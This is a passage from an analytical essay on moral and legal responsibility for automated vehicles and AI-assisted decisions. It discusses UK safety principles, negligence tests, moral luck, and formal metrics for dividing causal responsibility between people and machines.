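Tesla also said that McGee's foot had been on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. After a 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, the driver likewise blamed Autopilot, but investigators found that the accelerator had overridden it.

An override of this kind is good evidence that the driver had some control in the engineers' sense, because whoever is pressing the pedal is affecting the car's speed at that moment. A driver who says "the car was driving itself" is therefore wrong about at least part of the driving. The override also makes it harder for the driver to avoid a conviction by blaming the software.

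Pedal data alone can't establish fault. A driver might press the accelerator to show off, because they mistook it for the brake, or because they believed the car would still stop for obstacles, and the log would show the same pedal position in all three cases. Only the first driver is clearly reckless. The second may have been negligent or merely unlucky, and the third might have a claim against a manufacturer that failed to explain what pressing the pedal switches off. In the Key Largo case, the jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility despite its argument about the accelerator.

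## Why do judgements before and after an event differ?

The jurors in Miami were judging a crash that had already killed someone. A regulator deciding whether to allow a new kind of car on the road is judging millions of journeys that nobody has made yet. Both might say "the manufacturer is responsible for safety". The regulator would be giving the manufacturer a duty, while the jurors would be deciding whether it had failed in that duty badly enough to owe damages.

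### Seeing to it, and answering for it

Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond control*, call prospective responsibility forward-looking and retrospective responsibility backward-looking. The difference lies in the viewpoint of the person judging, whatever the date of the event. To say today who would be to blame if a driverless taxi hit a cyclist next year, one has to imagine that the collision has happened and that nobody can change it. An investigator who asks whether a manager should have kept a taxi's cameras clean before a collision last year has to imagine that the collision hasn't happened yet.

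Forward-looking responsibility is an obligation to see to it that something happens or doesn't happen. (Van de Poel also counts the virtue of being a responsible person as forward-looking.) According to the political philosopher Robert Goodin, someone with this obligation must make sure that some process will bring about the result, check from time to time that the process is still working, and step in if it isn't. This is close to an engineer's control loop, with the person as a slow controller who has a goal, feedback and a means of acting.

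Van de Poel and Sand give the example of the director of a public transport company, who is responsible for passengers' safety. The director doesn't drive the buses, but must make sure that the company hires qualified drivers, buys safe vehicles and inspects them regularly. It is fair to give somebody this responsibility if they can keep passengers safe in normal circumstances, even though nobody could do so in all circumstances.

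Backward-looking responsibility comes in three forms, and each requires a different amount of control:

- Accountability is an obligation to explain what happened. It requires only a reasonable suspicion that the person had control. If someone suddenly slaps a friend in the middle of a conversation, the friend may demand an explanation. The demand was reasonable even if the explanation turns out to be a seizure.
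- Blameworthiness requires that the person really did have guidance control, so the seizure rules it out.
- Liability, which for van de Poel and Sand includes a moral obligation to put things right, may require control only over the remedy. Once the seizure is over, the person who gave the slap should help the friend and perhaps call a doctor. Hart, among others, thought that moral liability also requires blame.

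A police officer at the motorway crash can therefore ask the driver to account for it before anyone knows whether the driver had time to brake.

*The Food Warden* (Robaey, Spruit and van de Poel, 2017) lists five conditions that engineering ethicists usually set for backward-looking responsibility: freedom of action, wrongdoing, foreseeability, capacity and causality. Forward-looking responsibility matters mainly to wrongdoing. In van de Poel's account, a person can do wrong by breaking a specific duty, such as a ban on using a phone while driving, or by failing to see to something they were responsible for.

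These two kinds of wrongdoing need different links to the harm. A driver who breaks the phone rule is accountable for a crash only if breaking it helped to cause the crash. If a lorry had fallen off a bridge in front of the car, the phone would have made no difference. But suppose a fleet manager was responsible for making sure the cameras stayed clean, never arranged an inspection, and a dirty camera then led to a crash. The manager has to account for the crash even if nobody has proved that an inspection would have found the dirt. That seems right, because the manager's neglect is the reason nobody knows what an inspection would have found. But that would not be enough to blame the manager for the crash. If it turned out that a passing lorry had splashed the camera two minutes before the crash, the manager would have a good reply about this crash, though not about the missing inspections.

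### Three ways for the two to come apart

The crewless ship's owner could keep the cameras clean and still see people die, or neglect the cameras and harm nobody. The transport company's director is in the same position. If a storm blows a tree onto a well-maintained bus and kills passengers, the director has done the job, but it was still right to make the director responsible for their safety beforehand.

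The law sometimes punishes a breach that has harmed nobody. Section 24 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes it an offence to give false information relevant to vehicle safety, or to withhold relevant information, even if no crash occurs.

Under strict liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for an injury even if it broke no duty of care. The payment then shows who bears the cost, but does not establish that the engineers were careless.

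### A fleet that kills fifty people instead of a hundred

The two judgements also differ because approval concerns how often a system does harm over many journeys, while a verdict concerns what happened to one victim on one journey.

Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some region, and an automated fleet making the same journeys would kill 50. Investigators study the 50 deaths and find that a careful driver would have avoided 30 of them and that nobody could have avoided the other 20. In some of the 30, for example, the fleet might have braked late for people carrying large objects, whom a human driver would have recognised at once.

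If the only alternative is to leave today's drivers on the road, the regulator has a strong reason to approve the fleet. But the families of 30 victims can truthfully say that a careful driver would not have killed their relative. Pointing out that the fleet saved other people does not answer their complaint, just as a surgeon who has saved fifty patients can still be negligent with the next one. However, these 30 deaths do not show that approving the fleet was a mistake.

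The British Act uses both comparisons. Section 2 requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and their use should make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The imaginary fleet clearly achieves the second aim. Whether it achieves the first depends on how many people it saved whom even careful drivers would have killed, and investigators can't learn that from the 50 deaths. A machine might save such people by reacting faster or seeing better in the dark.

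| People saved by the fleet whom careful drivers would have killed | Deaths if careful drivers made every journey | Is the fleet, with 50 deaths, as safe as careful drivers? | Is it safer than today's drivers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 + 10 = 30 | No | Yes |
| 30 | 20 + 30 = 50 | Yes, exactly | Yes |
| 40 | 20 + 40 = 60 | Yes, and safer | Yes |

In every row, 30 people die who would have survived with a careful driver. So even a fleet that is safer than careful drivers overall can have many crashes in which a court could reasonably find that the car drove badly. The people the fleet saves are also much harder to identify than the people it kills, because most of them will never learn that they were in danger.

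The public can make the opposite mistake by judging a whole fleet from one crash. On 27 June 2026 a Waymo taxi collided with a motorbike while turning right off the Old Kent Road in London. As O'Malley (2026) describes in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain...*, many people took a photograph of the scene as proof that such vehicles are dangerous. One collision is very weak evidence of how often such vehicles crash, though it may still be good evidence that the taxi made a bad turn, which is all the motorcyclist would need to show.

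### The British safety principles so far

The government published a draft statement of the principles on 17 June 2026 in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation ran until 9 September, according to the law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The statement was still a draft the next day, when the industry group ITS UK published its support in *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The statement will take effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it, and until then the government cannot authorise any vehicle to drive itself under the Act.

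The draft sets the minimum standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would have allowed a higher one. The government argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that requiring one would go beyond a planned UN regulation and delay vehicles that could save lives. It also points out that careful and competent drivers are better than average ones, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

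England's and Scotland's law commissions had earlier consulted on whether automated vehicles should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Respondents agreed only that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general. The choice matters for the imaginary fleet, which easily meets the average-driver standard, meets the careful-driver standard in two of the three rows, and fails the no-fault standard 30 times a year.

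Most of the ten draft principles describe behaviour. Self-driving vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, "maintain control over the vehicle at all times", respond to hazards proactively, adapt to the weather and behave predictably. "Control" here has its engineering sense of smooth and stable driving. The government expects that if each vehicle behaves as careful and competent drivers do, the vehicles together will be as safe as those drivers. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because assessors can check only the situations they think of. A fleet that brakes late for people carrying large objects might pass every test if none of the tests included such a person.

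Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government declined, partly because collision statistics become available only after the decision they are supposed to inform. For example, suppose that human drivers kill one person every 200 million miles and that a new fleet is equally dangerous. The fleet would still have a 95% chance of completing its first 10 million miles without killing anybody. A fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to provide good evidence that it was safer than human drivers, because an equally dangerous fleet would have only a 5% chance of doing the same.

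Less serious crashes happen more often, so they give useful evidence sooner. The consultation cites Waymo's research on 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States up to January 2025, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. By June 2026 the distance was more than 270 million miles, and Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes, as Fortune reported in November. These impressive results mostly concern ordinary human driving, so they bear more directly on the second aim of section 2 than on the first. Under the tenth draft principle, comparisons with human drivers should also use comparable places and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, so American figures alone would not satisfy it.

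A fall in total deaths can also hide a rise among some road users. If the imaginary fleet halved deaths overall but doubled cyclist deaths from 5 to 10, it would breach the sixth draft principle, under which vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users.

Although the government wrote the principles mainly for use before authorisation, it suggests that they could also help it to assess a particular collision afterwards and decide on sanctions. Under the Act, likewise, a vehicle needs only an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction to gain authorisation, but a single infraction afterwards gives the government grounds under section 8 to suspend or withdraw that authorisation, even if the vehicle still passes the test. The government need not use this power, and it would be unwise to withdraw a fleet that saves 50 lives a year because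 one car ran a red light. But it can investigate that car's mistake without showing that the whole fleet is unsafe.

### Judging a precaution by the odds beforehand

Negligence law judges people after an event but tries to do so by what they could have foreseen before it. The best-known formula for this comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a tugboat crew accidentally set a barge loose while the employee who was supposed to watch it was ashore. It drifted off and sank with its cargo of flour, as Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* recounts. Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame for leaving it unattended. His test was whether

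B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it and L the loss if the accident happens. Someone who omits a precaution that costs less than the loss it could be expected to prevent is at fault. Hand decided that the owner should have kept somebody aboard during working hours, because wartime crews were constantly moving barges in and out of the crowded harbour. The owner could have known that before the barge broke loose.

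Suppose a carmaker could spend $200 per car to add a sensor that would prevent a particular kind of fatal crash for a year. Each death counts as a loss of $10 million.

- If the probability of such a crash is 1 in 100,000 per car, the expected loss is $100. The sensor costs more than that, so the carmaker is not at fault for leaving it out.
- If the probability is 1 in 20,000, the expected loss is $500 and the carmaker is at fault.

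Under Hand's test, leaving out the $200 sensor is negligent if the probability of a crash, P, was above 1 in 50,000. The crash, the victim and the missing sensor could be identical on either side of that line. The jury is supposed to use the probability that a reasonable carmaker would have estimated before the crash. Afterwards, jurors may think only that $200 would have saved a life, which amounts to setting P at 1. Psychologists use the term "hindsight bias" for the tendency to overrate how predictable a known outcome was.

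Few precautions work perfectly, so P should be the amount by which the precaution reduces the risk. If the sensor prevented only half of these crashes, it would save $250 per car at odds of 1 in 20,000, and leaving it out would still be a fault. At odds of 1 in 30,000, it would save about $167, and leaving it out would no longer be a fault.

The right answer can also change as the carmaker learns more. Suppose it reasonably estimates the odds of a death at 1 in 100,000 per car and sells 40,000 cars, and two people die in the first year. It should have expected 0.4 deaths. Two could be bad luck, since there was about a 6% chance of at least that many, but 1 in 20,000 now looks like a better estimate. If the carmaker does nothing and a third person dies, it may be negligent about the third death without having been negligent about the first two. A manufacturer that keeps control of its cars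 through updates will have to make this judgement repeatedly.

Hand's test has an uncomfortable result for large fleets. If a company has 100,000 cars and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a death in a given year, the company can expect one death a year. Fitting the sensor to all of them would cost $20 million to prevent an expected loss of $10 million, so the company is not at fault. Yet it knew that somebody would probably die, and decided that preventing this was too expensive. A private motorist who declines to buy the sensor makes the same trade-off but will probably never see anybody die from it. Neither is at fault under the test, which is consistent, but a victim's family may find the company's calculation much harder to forgive. Making the company pay compensation without a finding of fault would answer part of their complaint.

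The numbers also make the test look more exact than it is. Courts rarely have a reliable value for P, and putting a price on a life is controversial. The test is most useful for reminding people which facts matter and when somebody needed to know them.

### Two careless operators

Under Hand's test, a person's fault doesn't depend on how things turned out. Suppose Amy and Ben each supervise an automated delivery van, and each looks at a phone for ten seconds on the same kind of street. Nobody crosses in front of Amy's van, but a child runs out in front of Ben's and is killed. Ben could have stopped the van if he had been watching the road. Amy and Ben took the same risk and knew the same things about it, but Ben may face a lawsuit and a prosecution, and many people would say he had done something much worse.

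Philosophers call this moral luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), it occurs when we can correctly judge someone morally even though a significant part of what we judge them for was beyond their control. Bernard Williams, who introduced the term, expected it to sound like a contradiction. Moral luck conflicts with the control condition for moral responsibility, which van de Poel and Sand call the control principle.

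Williams's main example was a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his old life to paint without knowing whether he will succeed. Williams thought only success could justify the choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* considers this argument less successful than Thomas Nagel's, and it seems a poor guide for judging risks to other people. A company that releases a badly tested van has still put other people's lives at risk, even if by luck nobody is hurt.

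*Moral luck* (Nagel, 1976) gives a better example, which involves negligence. Two otherwise conscientious drivers forget to have their brakes checked, and both sets of brakes fail, but only one driver encounters a child in the road. The drivers differ only in "resultant" luck, which is luck in how things turn out, and so do Amy and Ben. Nagel identified three more kinds of luck. Circumstantial luck affects which situations people face, constitutive luck affects what sort of people they are, and causal luck concerns how earlier events determine what they do.

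One reply, which goes back to Adam Smith, is that people deserve praise or blame only for their intentions. Amy and Ben would then be equally to blame, and anyone who judges Ben more harshly is making an understandable mistake. But luck also affects intentions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A third operator, Cara, might be as willing to look at a phone but never do so because nobody happens to message her. If luck can't make Ben worse than Amy, perhaps it can't make Amy worse than Cara either, and then it is hard to find anything to blame people for.

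Others reply that outcomes are evidence. A death suggests that the operator was probably very careless, so people who know little else can reasonably judge an operator more harshly when someone has died. This explains many everyday judgements but doesn't justify treating Ben as worse than Amy once a video shows that they behaved identically. It also explains why people like Amy usually escape notice, since few employers watch hours of video when there hasn't been an accident.

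Michael Zimmerman separates how much people are to blame from how many things they are to blame for. On this view, Ben is to blame for looking away and for the child's death, while Amy is to blame only for looking away, but they are equally blameworthy. Some philosophers reject this and accept moral luck because they think that killing a child is worse than not killing one, and that a theory that can't account for this conflicts with ordinary morality.

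Zimmerman's answer seems the best of these for automated systems, as long as we don't also expect Amy and Ben to owe the same things afterwards. Ben owes the child's parents an explanation, an apology and perhaps compensation. Amy owes them nothing, although her employer would be right to discipline her as severely as Ben. Williams noticed that even a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of their own will feel a special kind of regret that a bystander would not, and that people would think worse of a driver who shrugged it off. The driver still has something to answer for, even without being to blame.

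Criminal law mostly lets resultant luck (luck in how an act turns out) affect liability. Under section 25 of the Automated Vehicles Act, the offence of hiding safety information becomes aggravated if death or serious injury occurs. If two companies hid the same fault from the regulator and only one company's car later killed someone, only that company could be guilty of the aggravated offence. There are practical reasons for this, including the public's interest in having the courts recognise a death, but they do not imply that the managers of the luckier company behaved any better.

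### Accepting answerability in advance

Luck would matter less if people agreed before an event who would answer for it. In *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, Champagne and Tonkens (2023) propose that whoever activates a robot should first publicly agree to answer for whatever it does, including what nobody could foresee. They call this a "blank check". They first suggested it in 2015 for military robots, with a senior officer or politician as the volunteer, and now extend it to all robots that make their own decisions.

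They support this with a story in two versions. In the first, a robot that somebody else activated kills several people, and a mob blames you although you had nothing to do with it. In the second, you activated the robot after winning public support by promising to answer for any harm. The mob's anger seems far more justified in the second.

Champagne and Tonkens compare the blank check with four alternatives. In what they call framing, a community chooses someone to answer for the robot before it acts, without asking that person. The community could instead choose a scapegoat afterwards, or a martyr could volunteer afterwards. Finally, everyone could pretend that the robot itself deserves the blame. They argue that only the blank check is both voluntary and made before anyone knows the outcome. It should also deter people from activating dangerous robots, since they would know that punishment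 might follow.

Maximilian Kiener accepts that people can take on responsibility by declaring it, but objects that blame requires fault, which a declaration cannot create. Champagne and Tonkens reply that the robot would never have acted if the person had not vouched for it. They argue that indirect fault is enough if someone has agreed to accept it, particularly when no other fault can be found.

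Kiener has the stronger argument. If the person had no good reason to think the robot safe, activating it was reckless or negligent, and they are to blame whether or not they signed anything. If they did have good reason, the promise can't turn a reasonable decision into a bad one. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend defaults, but nobody thinks the guarantor has behaved dishonestly. Similarly, a blank check can oblige someone to explain, apologise, compensate the victims and stop the robot from repeating the harm, but it can't make them deserve punishment for what they could neither foresee nor prevent.

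Van de Poel and Sand's account of taking responsibility is more modest and more convincing. They describe a woman who worries about road safety in her neighbourhood but has no power over speed limits or traffic lights. She can reasonably take responsibility for making the streets safer if she has a realistic chance of gaining some control, for instance by organising her neighbours or standing for the city council. Her promise is forward-looking and commits her to acquiring the control she lacks. A person who activates a robot could likewise promise to monitor it, pay for improvements and learn how to stop it. Under the blank check, the person promises to take the blame even if such control never becomes possible.

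Deterrence is also less clearly an advantage than Champagne and Tonkens suggest. As they point out, nobody has to activate a robot. If the director of the imaginary fleet leaves it off, 100 people die each year instead of 50, but nobody holds the director answerable for the extra deaths. A director who signs the blank check and saves 50 lives a year becomes answerable for the remaining 50 deaths, including the 20 that no driver could have avoided. Champagne and Tonkens accept that people could receive praise for a robot's good deeds, but the prospect of praise might not do much to persuade a director who faces prison.

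Their proposal works best as a rule about who must respond when something goes wrong. The authorised self-driving entity in the British Act is already in a similar position, since it takes on general responsibility before the first journey. It must be of good repute and good financial standing so that it can meet its obligations. An individual who signs a blank check may have neither the money to compensate victims nor the authority to recall the robot, and an employee whose manager tells them to sign may have little choice.

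## Can control and responsibility be measured?

Jurors in Arizona have to assign percentages of fault, and engineers who design a supervised car have to decide how much to leave to the driver. Both might want a formula for how much a person contributed to an outcome, and computer scientists, engineers and philosophers have proposed several. Most measure some kind of causal responsibility, and a score of 0.5 means something different in each.

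### Counting what else would have had to change

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility for an outcome. It depends on how many other things would have had to change before the outcome hinged on this one party. If the smallest such number is k, the party's degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

A party that was not a cause at all gets 0.

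Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0. A voter could have changed the result only if five of the others had voted the other way, making the count 6 to 5. So k, the number of other votes that would have to change, is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 1/6. In a 6 to 5 win, k is 0 for each of the six winning voters, so each has a degree of 1, and the five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0.

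The winning voters' scores add up to 11/6 in the first vote and 6 in the second, so unlike a jury's percentages, they are not shares of a whole. The scores also don't measure how much each person may owe. If two rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same time and either alone would have broken it, each thrower scores 1/2. If breaking it took both rocks, each scores 1. Under joint and several liability, the owner could collect the full $100 from either thrower in both cases.

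In the motorway crash, the driver's late braking scores 1, because braking sooner would have prevented the crash. A software bug that hid the lorry also scores 1. But if a dirty camera would have hidden the lorry anyway, the bug and the dirt score only 1/2 each, and with a third such fault they would all score 1/3. A manufacturer could therefore lower the score of each fault by adding more faults. If the analyst instead treats the manufacturer as one party that either built a sound car or didn't, its score returns to 1, although only the analyst's choice of variables has changed.

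Chockler and Halpern find the same sensitivity in one of their own examples. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Her responsibility score is 1/2 in a model that records only who threw, but 1 in a model that also records whose rock hit. It returns to 1/2 if the analyst excludes the unlikely case in which Billy, who never misses, throws alone and misses.

The measure also ignores the size of a contribution. In another of their examples, a porch that can hold 999 pounds collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on it and another dumps 100. They give each person a score of 1/2. By their definition each should get 1, since removing either load would have prevented the collapse, but the two scores are equal in both cases.

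The formula is more convincing as a tool for checking designs. If a car has three braking circuits and any one of them can stop it, each circuit scores 1/3 for a successful stop, which means that the car can still stop if any two fail. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. It would have been, because criticality is harder to mistake for guilt.

### Blame as expected responsibility

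Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that a party should have expected before acting. They imagine a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. None of them knows who has it. They all fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Before firing, however, each had a 1 in 10 chance of being the one who would kill the prisoner, so each has a degree of blame of

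1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10

This fits Zimmerman's view that Amy and Ben, the two operators who looked at their phones, are equally to blame.

The degree of blame depends on whose probabilities are used. If the motorway driver waited for the car to brake, believing that it missed only 1 stationary vehicle in 1,000, the driver's degree of blame for waiting is 0.001. If the manual gave the figure as 1 in 5, a driver who had read it would have a degree of blame of 0.2. Someone who already knows how the journey ended would put it at 1. Chockler and Halpern point out that different legal theories have used what people actually believed, what they should have believed, and what they believe afterwards. Their formula does not specify which of these to use, and lawyers in negligence cases often argue about that choice. If actual beliefs are used, a driver who is foolishly certain that the car will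 brake has a degree of blame of 0.

They also show that the correct figure for what an action costs someone else can change after the event. For example, a farmer's insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs the neighbour $300. Before anyone is ill, the spraying costs the neighbour an expected $30. Once the neighbour has a cold, there is a 1 in 3 chance that the spraying made the difference, so the expected cost becomes $100.

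Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility measures causal contribution to a past outcome. Their degree of blame also takes the agent's foresight into account, but foresight is only part of what moral blame requires. As they acknowledge, neither score includes the agent's intentions or the merits of the alternatives.

### How predictable is the operator?

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, object that this kind of score needs a known set of actions and a known outcome. A designer needs an average over all the situations that a person and a machine will meet together. For a machine that advises and a person who decides, they define the person's share as

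H(X|Y) / H(X)

where X is the person's action and Y is the machine's output. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(X) is how uncertain an observer would be about the person's next action, and H(X|Y) is how much of that uncertainty remains once the observer has seen the machine's output.

Suppose an alarm on a production line goes off for half of the items, and the operator rejects half of the items and follows the alarm 90% of the time. An observer who can't see the alarm faces 1 bit of uncertainty, as with a coin toss. For one who can see it, the uncertainty is

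−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

so the operator's share is about 0.47. That may seem high for someone who departs from the alarm only one time in ten, but those departures are hard to predict. With the same balanced alarm, other habits give these shares:

| How often the operator follows the alarm | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
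| 100% | 0 |

An operator who decides by tossing a coin therefore gets a full share, and one who always does the opposite of what the alarm suggests gets 0, because every action can be predicted from the alarm. The formula measures how independent the person is of the machine, whether or not that independence is useful.

Douer and Meyer apply it to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets while an operator makes the final decision to fire. They assume that the operator is rational, knows how accurate the machine is, and wants the same results as its designers. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share falls below 20%, and if it is three times as good, the share is close to 0. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", because it may give someone role responsibility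 for the weapon's decisions without much causal responsibility for them.

They also propose their measure as a test of meaningful human control, because they assume such control requires some causal responsibility. But the model does not include time, so it gives the same score to an operator who must approve each shot and one who can only veto it, even if the operator has just two seconds to do so. It is also of little use for assessing Wood's commander, who sets a weapon's limits carefully and takes no further action after launch. The formula suits an office or a factory, where decisions repeat under stable conditions, much better than a motorway emergency.

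### Measured and perceived responsibility

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Sixty students played factory inspectors, judging items shown as rectangles. Defective items tended to be longer, but their lengths overlapped with those of good items, and the overlap was greater for half of the students. A red or green light showed how a classification system had classified each item. Each student judged 100 items with a system that was right 69% of the time and 100 with one that was right 87% of the time. Afterwards, the students rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

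| Student's task | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 69% accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | 87% accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easier | 69% accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easier | 87% accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The predictions were good except when students with the hard task had the better system. These students should have nearly always followed the light, but they often relied on their own judgment of the rectangles. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles altogether. In a second experiment, 30 other students behaved much the same way, and their measured share was 43%. When these students used an equally sensitive system set so cautiously that it flagged 80% of items, they relied on it far less, and their share rose to 85%.

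Across the six groups in the two experiments, average ratings followed the measured shares closely (r = 0.943). This correlation is based on only six averages, and individuals may have been much less accurate. The ratings also depended more on how good the students thought the system was than on their actual contribution.

"Perceived responsibility" here mostly means perceived contribution, because the statements used to measure it were about relying on the system. Another statement was that a human "remains responsible for the classification process". Students with the hard task and the better system rated it 4.3 out of 7, although they rated their own contribution at only 2.5. The statements differ too much for a strict comparison, but these students evidently did not think that a small contribution left a person with no responsibility.

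### Scoring a single decision

An average can't show who was responsible for one bad outcome. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals, after managers had failed to act on a warning from the bank's own risk system. The chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring a warning that turns out to be right, given that many warning systems give a lot of false alarms.

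They propose two scores for such cases: how much of the information behind the decision came from the person, and how reasonable the decision was. In their worked example, a system reports a signal, such as a fault in a machine. The probability of a fault is 72% on the system's evidence alone and 1% on the operator's own observation. Combined correctly, the two give a probability of 8%. The operator ignores the warning, but there is a fault. By their measure, the operator supplied 79% of the information, but the decision scores 100% for reasonableness because ignoring the warning had the better expected result, even though missing a fault has serious consequences. Someone who saw only the 79% might well make the mistake of blaming the operator.

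The reasonableness score has a technical flaw, because it depends on the units the analyst uses for costs and benefits. In another case, the slightly worse of two options scores 78%. If the units were a tenth of the size, every cost and benefit figure would be ten times as large, and the same choice would score about 9%. The score therefore means little unless everyone agrees on a unit first.

### Causing it and knowing better

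Other definitions try to capture moral responsibility by requiring both causation and knowledge. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees hold a person responsible for an outcome if the person's action caused it, by the necessary-element test, and the person believed that another action would have been less likely to cause it. For the knowledge condition, Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner suggest instead that the person must have believed that another action would have made the outcome itself less likely.

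*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) shows that each condition can excuse someone who should be held responsible. Suppose all ten members of a firing squad have live bullets and each is certain that the others will fire. No single shot changes the probability of death, so nobody is responsible under the second condition. Braham and van Hees's condition avoids this result, because each marksman could have avoided being a cause of the death by not firing. But Beckers also imagines an assassin who thinks there is a 60% chance that a partner will set off a bomb, and who makes the explosion certain by turning on a second switch. Because of the wiring, leaving the switch off had a 60% chance of helping to cause the explosion, while turning it on had only a 40% chance, so the assassin did the right thing under Braham and van Hees's condition.

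Beckers therefore starts with the outcome, and holds people who caused it responsible if they believed that another action would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely but been less likely to cause it. He also makes the test for causes stricter, because it could otherwise count one assassin's decision not to shoot as a cause of a death from another assassin's bullet.

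Beckers turns this into a degree of responsibility. Suppose two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment. One is known to shoot 90% of the time and the other 10%. The reliable assassin expected that holding fire would cut the victim's risk of death from 100% to 10%, while the hesitant one expected to cut it to 90%. Each assassin's degree of responsibility is that expected reduction plus α, the weight given to having been a cause, which gives 0.9 + α and 0.1 + α. Beckers doesn't fix α. If it is 0, the reliable assassin is nine times as responsible, and if it is 10, they are almost equally responsible.

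This definition is close to what Porter and colleagues call moral attributability, but it is easy to satisfy. A driver who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the car will fail to detect the lorry, and waits instead of braking, satisfies it because they believe that braking would make a crash less likely. So does anyone who drives to work when they could have stayed at home. Beckers leaves the drawbacks of the alternatives to a later theory of blame and sets aside responsibilities that come with a role, such as those of a ship's captain.

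He assumes that the control condition is met. For an AI system, he counts any action that results from "the correct operation of its program" as under its control. If its software was working as written, the motorway car was in control by that standard when it failed to brake. This makes the definition usable by a machine choosing between actions, which is one of his aims, but it is a much weaker idea of control than philosophers usually require for blame.

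### Dividing responsibility in models of systems

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) models a system as a game played by people and machines. Forward responsibility covers every way the game could go and depends on whether a group can prevent an outcome, while backward responsibility covers only what happened. Backward responsibility has a "strategic" form, which considers what the players knew during the game, and a "causal" form, which includes players who brought about the outcome unknowingly.

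Their forward responsibility is a power that someone may have without any duty to use it. That makes it closer to what other writers call control than to van de Poel's forward responsibility, which is an obligation.

They divide responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint gain or cost. Suppose the motorway crash would not have happened if the driver had braked sooner, or if the manufacturer had released a software update and the car's owner had switched updates on. The three can join a group one at a time in six possible orders. In four of these, the driver's arrival first enables the group to prevent the crash. The manufacturer's arrival does so in one order, and the owner's in the other.

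| | Shapley value | Chockler and Halpern's degree |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 2/3 | 1 |
| Manufacturer | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Owner | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Shapley values don't measure who was careless, although they add up to 1 like the percentages of fault a jury assigns. They do reflect how many people were involved. A voter on the winning side of a 100 to 99 vote gets 1/100, whereas Chockler and Halpern's formula gives that voter 1, the same as the only voter in a 1 to 0 win. Baier and colleagues warn that the values are "not intended to be compared" across types of responsibility, courses of events or models, so a lawyer could not use them to argue that a driver in one crash was more responsible than a driver in another.

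Later work applies these ideas to debugging. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (2024) divides responsibility among the parts of a system that has reached a bad state. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) also covers requirements that something good must happen, such as a lift eventually answering every call. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers systems that involve chance. Responsibility in this work is purely causal, and engineers can use it to decide where to look for a fault without blaming anybody.

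*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Siebert and colleagues, 2025) measures how far one road user's movement reduces another's safe options. If a car that cuts in leaves a cyclist two safe manoeuvres instead of eight, it has removed 75% of them. An automated car could calculate this before it moves. The measure can miss cases where two cars block the cyclist's way out and either would have blocked it alone, because if one car were absent, the other would still block it. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) addresses such cases by measuring the cars' combined effect.

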